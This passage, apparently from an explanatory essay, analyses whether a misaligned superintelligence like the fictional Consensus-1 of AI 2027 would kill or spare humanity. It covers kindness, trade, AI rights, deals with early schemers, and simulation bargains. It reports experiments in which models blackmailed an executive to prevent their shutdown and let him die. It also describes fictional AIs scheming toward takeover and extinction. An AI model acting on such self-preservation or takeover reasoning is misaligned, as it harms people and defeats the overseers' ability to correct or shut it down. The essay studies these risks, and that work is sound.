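These rankings are alarmingly unfair, but they put a positive value on human lives, which is all that slight kindness requires. On the logarithmic curves, going from one survivor to a thousand adds as much value as going from a million to a billion. An AI with those values would try hard to avoid human extinction but care much less about how many people it saved beyond the first few thousand. However, nobody asked GPT-4o to trade human lives for a galaxy, so the curves don't show whether it cares by shares or by amounts. The format also forces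 a model to answer even if it has no view, and a consistent habit of answering can look like a value.

The commenter with the peaches gave another reason to distrust quick answers. A model that sometimes picks "a preserved Earth" when asked once would have to keep picking it at every step of a long plan. If it had a 1% chance of picking it each time, the chance of doing so five times in a row would be one in ten billion.

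Some experiments test what models do rather than what they choose on paper. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes one in which researchers gave 16 models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google an ordinary business task and access to a simulated company's email. The models learned that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut them down. Several, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

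Anthropic, which ran this study in 2025, also tested a version in which the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. The model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services and leave him to die, and most of the models did so in at least some runs. Anthropic had deliberately made the situations extreme and given the models few other options. The models may also have suspected they were being tested. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it stated it was being tested.

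Even taken at face value, these results don't count strongly against slight kindness. The models had a lot to gain from the executive's death, which would keep them running and let them finish their task. A slightly kind AI would let someone die for a gain that large, but it would not kill eight billion people for a few trillionths more resources. A more relevant experiment would offer a model something trivial in exchange for a life. Today's assistants would presumably refuse, but because their developers train them to, it would be hard to tell whether they cared or had just learned the expected answer.

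The kindness of AI assistants in 2026 is weak evidence about Consensus-1, because we would expect it whether or not the race ending is right about what happens to AIs after much more training. AI 2027 also predicts that early models will behave fairly well, and it rates Agent-2, two generations before Agent-4, as "mostly aligned".

### What Agent-4 keeps of its early training

AI 2027 describes that later training in an appendix. Agent-3 first learns to predict human writing, which leaves it with roughly the concepts that people have. OpenBrain then trains it to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and the model comes to identify with that role. Longer training on difficult tasks gradually wears the identity away. Sometimes the meaning of a word shifts, so that a falsehood used as a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as dishonest. Agent-3's priorities can also shift. It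 reasons that it is supposed to be helpful and harmless as well as honest, and concludes that it may lie when a task requires it. Agent-4's more intense training then distorts the identity until it is unrecognisable.

Both of those examples are about honesty, which training would tend to erode because an AI that admits it failed will often score worse than one that hides the failure well. By Christiano's test, concern for people would erode in the same way only if it lowered Agent-4's scores. It is hard to see why it would, since Agent-4 spends its training writing code, doing research and running simulated companies, and caring whether humanity survives would rarely interfere with that work.

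Concern for people could still fade from disuse, much as Agent-3's original reason for flattering people did, because nothing reinforces a motive that never affects the work. The copies of Agent-4 also go through about a decade of their own history in two months, with ideas spreading and changing among them as they would in a human culture. Kindness could easily disappear during that time, but it could also survive, since nothing in the process specifically selects against it.

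AI 2027 specifies that Agent-5's design will not involve "caring the slightest bit about the Spec". The Spec is OpenBrain's rulebook, which ranges from broad principles to particular words the model shouldn't use, and an AI could reject it and still care about people. AI 2027 compares Agent-4 to an adult who grew up in a religion and no longer believes, and Agent-5 to that adult's child, who grows up without it. Such children usually skip the rituals but still think that murder is wrong. However, they also learn morals from neighbours, schools and friends, whereas Agent-5's principles come entirely from Agent-4.

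Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Agent-4 has no concern for humanity's preferences, but they stress in a footnote that they are uncertain about this particular point. They think it "quite plausible" that Agent-4 would care to some extent about people's wellbeing, rights or preferences. They did argue that training would replace the Spec with other goals, but the footnote strongly suggests that they openly assumed no kindness would remain, because the story needed a specific AI.

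The killing is harder to explain if Agent-4 might care about people. Agent-5's job was to keep Agent-4's options open. Killing everyone before Agent-4 had decided which of its drives it endorsed could have destroyed something it turned out to want, though the stored brain scans would have made some of the damage reversible. Agent-4 may have finished deciding before the attack. The AIs think so fast that a century passes inside the Agent-5 collective in the first half of 2028, and the attack comes two years after that. AI 2027 doesn't reveal what Agent-4 decided.

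Consensus-1 also had a second chance to inherit some kindness, from the Chinese AI. Suppose each of the two AIs had the 35% chance of being slightly kind that Greenblatt gives. If the chances were independent, there would be a 58% chance that at least one was slightly kind. If only one was, the other would have little reason to refuse a request that took only a few trillionths of their joint resources, so the compromise would probably include it. But the chances wouldn't be independent, because DeepCent had built on a stolen copy of Agent-2 and the two companies were racing to train their AIs for much the same work. If the AIs were so alike that both were kind or neither was, the chance would fall back to 35%.

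## Whether the AI would trade with humans

An AI with no kindness might still spare people if it gained more by trading with them than by killing them. The trade wouldn't have to be worth much, since killing everyone gains a patient AI only a few trillionths of what it could eventually have. People who hope for this usually appeal to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's 1817 principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything.

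In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky gives the example of two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Time for 10 hot dogs | Time for 15 buns | Total work without trade | Total work with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

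Freedonia is faster at making both hot dogs and buns. But in the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could bake 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes. Freedonia therefore bakes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries end up with the same food as before for less work. They would still gain from trading if Freedonia became a million times faster at making both.

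### Wages and land

Sylvania is better off trading than not, but its workers may still not earn enough to live on. Freedonia would never pay more than 2.25 buns for a hot dog, because it could make one itself in the time it takes to bake that many. A Sylvanian makes one hot dog an hour, so a ten-hour day earns at most 22.5 buns. A worker who needs 25 buns' worth of food and fuel a day eventually starves. Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will go on existing.

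The arithmetic also assumes that Freedonia can't take Sylvania's land. The trade saves Freedonia one hour, in which it could bake 3.75 buns. Suppose it could seize the land without effort or losses and get 2 buns' worth of extra food from it over the same period. Freedonia does better by trading. Now suppose that new machines let it make everything twice as fast and get twice as much from each field. The trade saves it only half an hour, which is still worth 3.75 buns, but the land is now worth 4. Each further improvement makes the land more valuable without increasing the gain from trade. Yudkowsky thinks this is why Europeans didn't simply trade with Native Americans and leave them their land, which could be worth more to the Europeans than the labour of the people living on it.

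To be worth feeding, a worker would have to produce more value than a superintelligence could get by using the same land or power to run AI chips. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. As a rough estimate, solar panels covering that area would produce around 80 kilowatts on average, enough to run several dozen of today's best AI chips. Growing the food indoors under lamps would free most of the land but might use 5 to 10 kilowatts per person, still enough for several chips.

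An AI strong enough to take the land could also make people work for nothing. A commenter on the 2024 post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* pointed out that a superintelligence able to do this wouldn't need to trade with people, though it probably wouldn't care enough about what they produce to trade with them or force them to work.

### Ants and better trading partners

A common objection to the idea that AIs would trade with humans is that people don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Katja Grace, 2023) argues that this is only because we can't talk to them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase away other insects and carry glue into cracks. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. People can't force ants to do this work, and they can't offer to pay for it,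 because ants wouldn't understand the offer and might not remember it five minutes later. AIs and humans can talk to each other, so this obstacle wouldn't apply.

People trade with some much weaker animals when both sides can signal what they want. In parts of Africa, wild birds called honeyguides lead people to bees' nests. The people smoke out the bees and take the honey, and the birds eat the wax. But the practice has faded in places where people have easier ways to get sugar.

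Grace accepts that humans could become obsolete in a similar way. AIs may eventually be able to do everything that people can, whereas ants can do some things that people can't. She thinks AIs might become very powerful well before then, in which case people would still have niche uses for a while.

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in response to her. He argues that a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could "rearrange your atoms into an even better trading partner". In a footnote, he adds that it could instead use the atoms to build a drone it wouldn't have to pay, with material left over for fuel. The atoms are a weak motive, since all human bodies weigh about half a billion tons, far less than one large asteroid. But people also use land and power that could support machines, and his argument works just as well if the AI wants those.

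Soares doesn't address Grace's further argument that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. Homeowners would gladly leave honey in the garden for ants that agreed to move out of the kitchen. Similarly, people could have offered to leave the land that Consensus-1 wanted. Consensus-1 would then not have needed the biological weapons or the drones. But people would have needed somewhere to go, and Consensus-1 might have lost up to 17 trillionths of its eventual resources by building them shelters. An indifferent AI would accept the offer only if it would lose more than that by killing everyone, counting the risk that the attack would go wrong.

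### Legal rights for AIs

Trade is more likely to keep the peace while each side can still hurt the other. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, models the conflict as a game. An AI is currently its owner's property, and an owner who finds that it has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, which the AI will want to prevent. Each side gets 3,000 points if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, they get 1,000 each. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would prefer peace.

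A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because if either side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue, as corporations already can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it liked. Courts could enforce deals of that size. If each deal were worth 3 points to each side, 1,667 deals would be worth more than the 5,000 points from a successful attack. Peace would then be the better outcome for both sides. They could still go to war out of mistrust, since attacking remains the best response to an attack.

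This result requires both parties to be very patient. Salib and Goldstein write that if the parties cared less about later deals, they would generally need more deals. But if each deal were worth 0.1% less to them than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000 points. The model also treats conquest as a one-time gain, while an AI that seized everything could keep investing it. Consensus-1's economy keeps growing after everyone is dead. An AI in that position would prefer peace only if people added more to its future than it could get from the resources they use.

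Salib and Goldstein recognise that whether an AI would trade with humans depends on which resource is scarce. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it might hire people to maintain its servers, even though it could do the job better, because controlling repair robots would use computing time it wants for finding primes. But people need energy to live, unlike AI chips, so if the AI is short of energy, it does better to take the power supply and let them starve. Early in 2030, Consensus-1 is covering prairies and icecaps with solar panels, which suggests that it is short of land and energy.

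They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging for the period when AIs and humans are roughly matched, but they involve groups that couldn't easily wipe each other out.

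In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so making peace gives them another 20% to divide. Consensus-1 can expect almost 100% from fighting, because it is nearly certain to win and its weapons leave the factories intact. People could survive on a few trillionths of the resources, so both sides might still prefer a bargain, but only if attacking would leave the AI slightly worse off than giving up that share. Salib and Goldstein don't expect rights to restrain an AI with so little to lose. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs that people consider for rights are already that powerful.

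### Would AIs protect human property?

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, hopes that property rights would protect people for longer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a forum post that shared an early version of the paper, Barnett (2024) wrote that the paper matched many of his own thoughts. He has argued that if AIs far surpass humans, people will be easy to defeat, but there will be little point in defeating them because AIs could become much richer than people just by selling their work.

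*On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labour. Barnett answers that they could live on transfers such as pensions, as retired people do now, while others lived on their investments. He thinks AIs would have a selfish reason to let people keep this income, because an AI that helped rob humans would weaken the rules that protect its own property, and newer AIs might then rob it.

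This argument works only if the AIs fear one another and can't agree to rob only humans. Colonial powers often enforced property rights among their own citizens while taking land from everyone else, and AIs could tell themselves apart from humans at least as easily. In the race ending, the two most powerful AIs cooperate against humanity and then merge into Consensus-1. It has no rival that might rob it, so it wouldn't need a rule against robbery.

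### From salaries to scrap

In AI 2027, people are valuable trading partners for about a year. The special economic zones of 2028 attract displaced workers with huge salaries and shares in the new companies. The young robot economy depends on shipments from the human economy, which also has a lot of equipment to take apart. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect trade to matter less as the robot economy grows, because it can make more of its own supplies and comes to need more than people could provide.

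In the race ending, people have little left to sell the AI by 2029 except scrap. Salib and Goldstein describe this kind of trade, in which AIs might buy resources from people whose labour was worthless, but only until the AIs had bought whatever they wanted.

By 2030 most people live on a basic income, and the only thing they still give Consensus-1 in return is their consent. In 2028 the AIs had a reason to trade for that consent, because they needed permission to build factories and weapons. In 2030 Consensus-1 still asks before it builds on people's land, but nobody could stop it if it didn't.

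Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart make a deal in 2029 because both are heavily armed and want to avoid a fight. Humans have put the AIs in charge of their weapons and can't threaten either one, so the AIs don't have the same reason to bargain with them.

### Promises after power has shifted

Suppose Agent-5 promised in 2027 to look after people forever. By 2030 it would gain a little by breaking the promise, and nobody could punish it. People could rely on such a promise only if breaking it would still hurt the AI, or if the AI wanted to keep it anyway.

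Salib and Goldstein suggest preparing a "dead hand", a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over. This would hurt the AIs much more than people, who can manage with older computers. It wouldn't have to work every time, because even a moderate chance of losing chip production could make an attack unattractive. But people would have to keep control of it. By 2029 the AIs design the weapons and run the factories, so they could probably disable it before attacking. Separately, an AI might keep its word to impress aliens it expected to deal with later.

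Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart solve this problem between themselves by writing their compromise into the goals of a shared successor, Consensus-1, so neither has to trust the other to behave well later. Because they design it together, each can check what the other has done.

Officially, the same agreement protects people, because Consensus-1 is supposed to want everyone to flourish. If it did, its promise would remain credible however powerful it became. But humans can't understand the system well enough to check. They get the same kind of promise as the AIs, without being able to discover that theirs is false.

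### When a deal was still possible

A deal was possible until about December 2027, because people could probably still have shut Agent-5 down until then. They were in a much stronger position in October, when the committee came within a few votes of restricting Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, the committee eventually shuts Agent-4 down. An AI facing that risk might have preferred a guaranteed share of the future to a chance of getting all of it.

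The share of resources the AI demanded would depend on its chance of taking over. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would want at least a tenth of the reachable universe to give up a 10% chance, and at least nine-tenths to give up a 90% chance. An AI with diminishing returns would settle for less, but the share it demanded would still rise as its position improved. Developers would therefore get better terms from an early, weak AI than from a later one.

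*Making Deals with Early Schemers* (Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) proposes bargaining with AIs that are misaligned but too weak to take over. Developers would offer such an AI a later reward for admitting its real goals or working honestly. The AI might accept because the company could soon replace it with a model with different goals. People wouldn't have to trust the AI to keep promises after a takeover, since it would do its part first and the deal would be meant to keep humans in power.

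The AI would have to trust the humans instead, and current law gives it little reason to. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company can break its promises to an AI without penalty and has a strong motive to do so. If an AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. Enforceable contracts would give the AI some protection, and a company that had kept its word to earlier models would be easier to trust.

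These arrangements would have to be in place before anyone urgently needed them. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have rights by the time one is powerful enough to threaten people, and preferably sooner. They would also bar AIs from improving their own capabilities without human oversight. In the scenario, Agent-5 is running by November 2027, about two months after Agent-4 appears. Legislatures rarely act that quickly, so the law would probably have to change before the safety team finds its first evidence against Agent-4.

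## Bargains with aliens, simulators and other absent parties

By 2030 people have almost nothing left to offer Consensus-1, but someone else might reward it for keeping them alive. This could be a civilisation it meets millions of years later, or one it can never meet. A small reward could be enough, because delaying a month to build shelters would reduce what Consensus-1 could eventually reach by only about 17 trillionths. It should accept any offer it expects to be worth more than that.

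Greenblatt gives two reasons an AI might keep people alive. It might be kind, or outside parties might offer it something in return. He thinks it could be enough for a tiny fraction of powerful beings to spend a modest share of their resources on keeping people alive. But the AI would also have to care about what they offered, and he doesn't take that for granted.

### Aliens who would buy people

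The simplest bargain would be with an alien civilisation that Consensus-1 meets as it spreads. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares, 2022) suggests that an AI might scan people's brains before killing them, in case it later meets aliens who want the scans. Friendly aliens might then give the people a small part of their territory to live in. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* wondered why aliens would be more likely than the AI itself to want humans around. One answer is that there may be many alien civilisations, and only one has to be interested.

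Consensus-1 keeps scans from which it could revive people, but it would have to wait a long time to sell them to aliens, because it expects none within about fifty million light years. Even if both civilisations were already spreading towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they would not meet for about 25 million years. A patient AI might still keep the scans, since storing them takes almost no resources.

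Selling living people would be a bigger gamble. Consensus-1 would have to accept the month's delay now, then maintain a human population for about eighty times as long as our species has existed, without knowing whether a buyer would ever appear. If it saw a 1% chance of meeting aliens who would give extra for living humans, they would have to give a hundred times what the delay had lost, or about 25 galaxies, for it to break even. A civilisation with billions of galaxies could spare 25, but that is a lot to give for the survival of strangers.

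The aliens would also arrive long after the killing. Compassionate aliens who found only scans would probably buy them, because they could do nothing else for the victims. Consensus-1 could predict this and conclude that it didn't need to spare anyone. To save lives, the aliens would need a policy of paying much less for scans of people the AI had killed, and Consensus-1 would have to expect that policy before meeting them. Alien buyers therefore give Consensus-1 a good reason to scan people but only a weak reason not to kill them.

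Soares adds that the aliens might not be nice, and that the highest bidder might want human minds for purposes the humans would hate. He also objects to calling this a trade between humans and the AI, since people would just be relying on "the competence and compassion of aliens".

### The simulation bargain

A civilisation that succeeded where humanity failed, and gave its superintelligence the right goals, might also reward an AI for sparing humans. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted on an internet forum in 2007, and works out a detailed version.

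The successful civilisation spreads across much of the universe. It then runs many simulations of societies about to build a superintelligence. These are realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, it can use real planets under a fake sky. When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does.

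To earn the reward, the AI has to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then change its own code so that it will never harm humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it makes itself much smarter or tests whether its world is real. If it does, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, they stop it and give it at most a computer to run on.

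An AI that takes over the real world can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the probability it gives to being in one, *R* the reward for sparing people, and *C* what it would lose by sparing them in the real world. Sparing them pays if

*p*·*R* > *C*.

This condition is slightly too strict, because the AI loses *C* only if its world is real. The exact condition is *p*·*R* > (1 − *p*)·*C*. If the AI would lose one planet and could win ten, it should spare people whenever *p* is above 1/11.

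Matolcsi acknowledges that the delay is a much larger part of *C* than the planet is. Assuming that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away, he estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of its resources. If the AI and the aliens met at the halfway point, the loss would actually be nearer three parts in a hundred million, but a reward of one ten-millionth, which he thinks people could quite easily fund, would still be about three times the loss. If sparing people took only a month and there were no aliens, the same reward would be enough even if *p* were one in 6,000.

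The size of *R* depends on how rich and generous the simulators are. Matolcsi calculates that if everyone alive today received an equal share of the universe, 80 people could together provide a hundred-millionth of it. The reward also has to be something the AI wants and the simulators are willing to give. If an AI loved hunting foxes, Matolcsi would offer it thirty planets with robot foxes that feel nothing, instead of ten planets with real ones.

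It might seem that the simulators could make *p* as high as they liked by running more simulations. Suppose that a share *s* of civilisations like ours succeed, and that each of these runs *N* simulations. For every AI that takes over a real world, there are then *s*·*N*/(1 − *s*) AIs that take over a simulated one, so sparing people pays if

*s*·*N*·*R* > (1 − *s*)·*C*.

*N*·*R* is the total reward that each successful civilisation gives out. Running ten times as many simulations for a tenth of the reward leaves that total unchanged, so it doesn't help persuade the AI. Whether the bargain works depends on how often civilisations succeed and how much they spend. If 10% succeed, each has to spend nine times *C*, or about 150 trillionths of its resources, for a month's delay. If one in a million succeeds, each has to spend 17 millionths. If fewer than about one in 60 billion succeed, even spending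 everything would not be enough.

Matolcsi accepts that the number of simulations wouldn't matter to an AI that strictly maximised its expected gain. He would still run a lot of them, because an AI that reasons more like a person might be swayed by a high chance of being in one. Despite his title, he says there is no clever trick, because people in luckier worlds save people in unluckier ones by giving up planets they could have filled with happy lives.

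### Cooperating without contact

*Acausal trade* is cooperation between parties who can't communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other does. *Decisions are not about changing the world* discusses a standard example of the reasoning behind it, in which a woman and her twin each choose whether to cooperate. Suppose they think exactly alike, and each can either take $1 for herself or have $3 sent to the other. Each is a dollar better off taking the dollar, whatever her twin does. But they will make the same choice, so they get $3 each if they give and only $1 each if they take.

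Philosophers disagree about what a twin should do. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that an agent who follows evidential decision theory picks the act that gives her the best range of outcomes. An agent who follows causal decision theory does the same but holds fixed whatever she can't control. The evidential twin gives, because her giving is strong evidence that her sister gives too. The causal twin treats her sister's choice as fixed and takes the dollar.

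In the trade that might save people, the AI spares its humans and the successful civilisation spends some of its resources on what the AI wants, each because it predicts that the other will do its part. The successful civilisation could even be humanity. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches, and people might have kept control of their AI in some of them.

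Matolcsi thinks this is basically the same deal as the simulation bargain, but the simulations make it work on more kinds of AI. An AI that follows causal decision theory would refuse to trade with a civilisation it can't affect. But it might still spare people if it thought it could be in a simulation, because there sparing them would cause the simulators to reward it.

A looser version, called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), doesn't require the AI to predict anyone in particular. If the universe is big enough, it contains many agents who reason alike, so an agent that does a little for other agents' goals has evidence that they are doing a little for its own. Christiano thought this was enough to make an AI care a very small amount about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. Soares replied that ECL had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

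### What the AI would gain

In a 2022 essay, Soares argues against the belief that AIs with sophisticated decision theories will naturally cooperate with people. He uses a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a box only if it predicts that you will turn down a second box holding $1,000. You should leave the $1,000 as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. In Soares's variant, the predictor fills the first box whatever you are going to do, so you should take both.

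He thinks that people who build a misaligned AI are like the second predictor. They can't tell whether the AI would reward them for releasing it, so they release it either way, and the AI gains nothing by rewarding them. This is a strong argument against expecting gratitude from Consensus-1, but it doesn't rule out the simulation bargain, since the simulators would watch what each AI did and reward only those that spared people.

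Soares also doubts that simulators would reward kindness to humans, since they might just as well reward an AI for pursuing its own goals skilfully, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that an AI wondering who would simulate the Earth at this moment in history should think first of the Earth's descendants. Some of them might be misaligned AIs, but he thinks a civilisation that still cared about humans would have at least as much reason to run the simulation.

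Soares expects an AI to recognise the real world by how much computing power it contains. For instance, a simulation might be unable to fake a stock market's reaction to superintelligent trading without simulating huge numbers of human brains. This test would expose simulations run on today's computers, but it is much less convincing against a civilisation with billions of galaxies, which could also interfere with the AI's thoughts.

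A commenter under Matolcsi's post suggested that the victorious AIs could run simulations of their own, to convince younger AIs that nobody would reward them for sparing people. Matolcsi answered that the AIs would also have to outbid the humans, and he thinks some humans would devote far more resources to saving the Earth than an AI would to destroying it.

### Whether anyone could or would pay

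Soares's most serious objection is that *s* could be extremely small. Someone may give humanity a 20% chance of success because they are unsure whether nearly all branches starting from today succeed or nearly all fail, not because they think 20% of them succeed. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, only about one branch in 40 billion trillion would succeed, and the survivors couldn't buy a single star for the others with everything they owned.

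Matolcsi thinks history is more chaotic than that. He also sees no reason to count only branches that split off today, since a civilisation that split off 200 years ago could still be similar enough to make the same bargain. Soares agreed that fifty years is long enough for quantum chance to change who is born, which makes success in some branches much more plausible. But he argued that civilisations in more distant branches would have many more failed civilisations to rescue and would find it hard to work out which ones had really existed.

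The two then discussed a bet in private, and Soares withdrew that last argument. He accepted that a successful civilisation could watch for real societies in its own territory that were about to lose control of an AI. But he pointed out that it could then openly buy the people, so he thinks the scheme is easier to understand as a sale to nearby aliens. He conceded that some aliens might pay because they had agreed to help each other, but he expects many to buy people for stranger reasons.

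Even a civilisation that could bargain with the AI might prefer not to. Soares thinks friendly civilisations can do more good in their own worlds, where they don't have to give a hostile AI anything first. Matolcsi admits the bargain is a bad deal for anyone who only wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. He would make the bargain because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

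Matolcsi might feel differently after a million years of safety. One commenter compared his promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that the adult might well keep a solemn promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on them. The AI wouldn't know whether Matolcsi would keep his word, but this only reduces the value of the offer. If it thought there was a 50% chance that he would, he could compensate by promising twice as much.

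### An AI that isn't interested

Consensus-1 might also ignore the offer, even if accepting would be in its interest. Matolcsi compares such an AI to a shrewd politician who would never give up something tangible for a reward from simulators nobody has seen. He doubts that an AI with this attitude could take over, but doesn't rule it out.

Acausal trade is easier to dismiss than the simulation bargain. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that taking both boxes is rational even in a version of Newcomb's problem where those who do so usually end up poorer. An extremely capable AI could agree. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents who follow acausal theories won't necessarily gain more resources than others, so competition may not produce such agents.

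Some misaligned AIs might be unusually easy to influence. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that AIs that mainly want reward, or want developers to keep using them, might respond to incentives from people with no access to the company training them. Such AIs often need little to be satisfied. For an AI that only wants to survive, Matolcsi would offer guaranteed survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans, a 50% chance of survival if it only spared people, and at most 25% if it harmed them unnecessarily. Consensus-1 is harder to satisfy because it wants to keep gaining knowledge and resources.

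### Rewards and threats

If an AI would change its behaviour because of what distant simulators might do, they could threaten it as well as reward it. For example, they could simulate many copies of the AI and make those that disobeyed miserable. Soares thinks a sensible AI would refuse, because giving in would encourage others to threaten it. He thinks it would refuse even someone mad enough to carry out the threat after being refused, because giving in would also reward anyone who could convincingly pretend to be that mad.

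Matolcsi wants to avoid threats for moral reasons too. Under his plan, an AI that refuses the bargain can still have a computer to run on, and the simulators should try to make every AI they create glad to exist. But Soares objected that an AI concerned with the experiences of all its copies would see the plan as a threat anyway. It is hard to tell whether the 25% offer is a threat, because it is generous compared with never existing but looks like a punishment to an AI that expected to survive.

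The bargain could also put people in danger. If AIs learned that a civilisation would pay to protect humans, some might create humans and threaten to hurt them unless it paid. Greenblatt lists threats as one possible motive for harming people after a takeover, and thinks they would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. He generally finds it unclear why anyone would care about killing such a powerless group, but an offer to pay for their safety would give someone a reason to threaten them. A commenter advised Matolcsi not to commit yet, and he proposed a weaker promise, to go ahead only if he found no serious new drawbacks.

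### What Consensus-1 could sell

Matolcsi warns that his bargain would do little to stop an AI from killing people to win a fight for power. That concern doesn't apply in the race ending, because Consensus-1 already has all the power when it kills everyone. Its known goals would also be fairly easy to satisfy, since they include gaining knowledge, and a much older civilisation could share its existing scientific results at almost no loss to itself.

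The timing is less promising. Agent-5 becomes vastly more intelligent in early 2028 without first binding itself to protect people, so it breaks Matolcsi's rules before Consensus-1 even exists. More lenient simulators might still reward Consensus-1 for sparing everyone in 2030. But it kills them just before it spreads through the solar system, which is an odd order for such a cautious AI. Colonising space first would force any simulators to simulate a much larger world and give Consensus-1 better evidence about whether its own world was real. Waiting three years would lose it only about 600 trillionths of its resources. Nothing in the race ending suggests that Consensus-1 considers colonising space first.

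Instead, it has the scans. Matolcsi would pay two planets for scanned people if the AI ran them in a virtual world and they had experiences like ours, compared with ten for leaving everyone physically alive. Consensus-1 would therefore get nothing from him by 2035, since it has only stored its scans. If it ran them, it would get a fifth of the full reward for almost no effort. Sparing people would then have to be worth the difference, so the condition becomes

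*p*·(*R* − *R*/5) > *C*.

The full reward would need to be only a quarter larger than if scans earned nothing. But if the buyer gave the same reward for running scans as for living people, the left side would be zero, and Consensus-1 would have no reason to spare anyone's body.

Some buyers would probably pay the same for both. A civilisation of uploaded minds, for instance, might assume that a running scan is the original person. Others might not need to pay the AI at all. Soares suggests that distant friends could run "rescue simulations" of the dead themselves. The bargain would keep people physically alive only if enough buyers cared about living bodies, as Matolcsi does. Consensus-1 expected that enough of them would.

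## Estimates of how many people would die

In September 2025, Greenblatt weighed the reasons AIs might kill or spare people and guessed that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about a 25% chance of literal extinction. He also guessed that around half of the people now alive would die, on average over all the ways a takeover could go. He called his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he showed most of his working.

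### How Greenblatt gets to 25%

Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small reason to keep people alive, either its own kindness or a reward from someone else. He gives a 20% chance that a small reason isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing other AIs or never gets around to acting on it. He lowers this to 15% because he sees a 30% chance that the AI would care much more, enough to devote over a thousandth of its resources to people.

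Multiplying 85% by 85% gives a 72% chance that most people survive the expansion. Greenblatt raises this slightly because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The 15% equals his estimate of the chance that the AI has no reason to spare anyone. He doesn't say he derived one from the other, but they should be close if, as he argues, an all-powerful AI with no such reason would kill everyone.

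He adds two smaller risks. The AI might kill people to gain or keep power. He guesses that this would kill 25% of people on average and gives it a 5% chance of causing extinction, assuming the expansion doesn't. The AI might also actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, which he thinks has a 4% chance of ending in extinction.

The three extinction risks add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. Multiplying the chances of surviving each one would be more accurate and would put the total extinction risk at 22%, but the difference is trivial for guesses this rough. He then estimates that 35% of people would die in the 75% of cases without extinction. That adds about 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about half of humanity.

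Greenblatt doesn't derive the 35%, but his other guesses imply a similar figure. Those guesses imply that when expansion and the struggle for power don't cause extinction, expansion kills about 16% of people on average and the struggle for power kills about 21%. If the two are independent, about 34% of people die from one or the other. So about half of the deaths he expects happen in futures where humanity survives.

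### Which guesses matter most

The table shows how the danger from expansion changes with two of Greenblatt's inputs. It leaves out his small allowance for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, so his own inputs give 28% instead of 25%.

| Chance the AI has a reason to spare people | Chance the reason isn't enough | Chance expansion kills a large share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 28% |
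| 85% | 30% | 41% |
| 70% | 15% | 41% |
| 50% | 15% | 58% |
| 12% | 15% | 90% |

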